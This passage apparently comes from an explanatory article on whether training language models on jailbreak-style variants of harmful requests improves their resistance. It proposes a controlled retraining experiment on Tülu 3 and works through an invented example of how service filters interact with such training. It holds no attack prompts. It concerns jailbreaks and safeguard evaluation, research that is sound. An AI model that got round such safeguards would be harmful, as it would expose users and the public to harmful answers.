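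The researchers also replaced Tülu 3's safety data with the same number of examples from other public collections, including two from NVIDIA. Weaknesses were still much more similar among models from the same pretraining run than among models from different runs. So the pattern isn't specific to Tülu 3's data, but this comparison doesn't show which collection gives better protection.

### A comparison that would isolate the effect

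A developer could test what jailbreak-style variants contribute to a released model by running the whole training recipe twice from the same base model. One run would include the variants and harmless look-alikes. The other would replace them with the same number of direct harmful requests and direct harmless prompts. Everything else would stay the same. Both runs would include preference training and reinforcement learning, because these later stages weakened jailbreak resistance in Tülu 3 and apparently strengthened it in Olmo 3.1.

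The developer would need to train each version several times with different random orders, preferably on more than one base model, to separate the effect from ordinary variation. They would then test every model on jailbreaks from outside the rewriting procedure, attacks that adapt to each model, and harmless look-alikes.

Testing both versions with and without the service's filters would show whether training on variants still helps when the filters are on. In the invented example, this training reduced harmful answers from 40% to 10% without filters. If the filters missed 5% of these cases for each version, the rates would fall to 2% and 0.5%. But the attacks that still worked after training might be unusually well disguised. If the filters missed 15% of those, the second rate would be 1.5%, and training on variants would have reduced the service's rate of harmful answers by only half a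 percentage point.

Ai2 has released the data and code for Tülu 3, so an outside group could use it to run the part of the comparison without filters. Fine-tuning the 8B model took 192 GPU-hours (32 GPUs for six hours), and the final reinforcement learning run took another 520. Training each of the two versions three times would therefore take about 4,300 GPU-hours, not counting preference training. Only the developer of a closed service could run the comparison on it, because outsiders can't retrain the model or turn off its filters.
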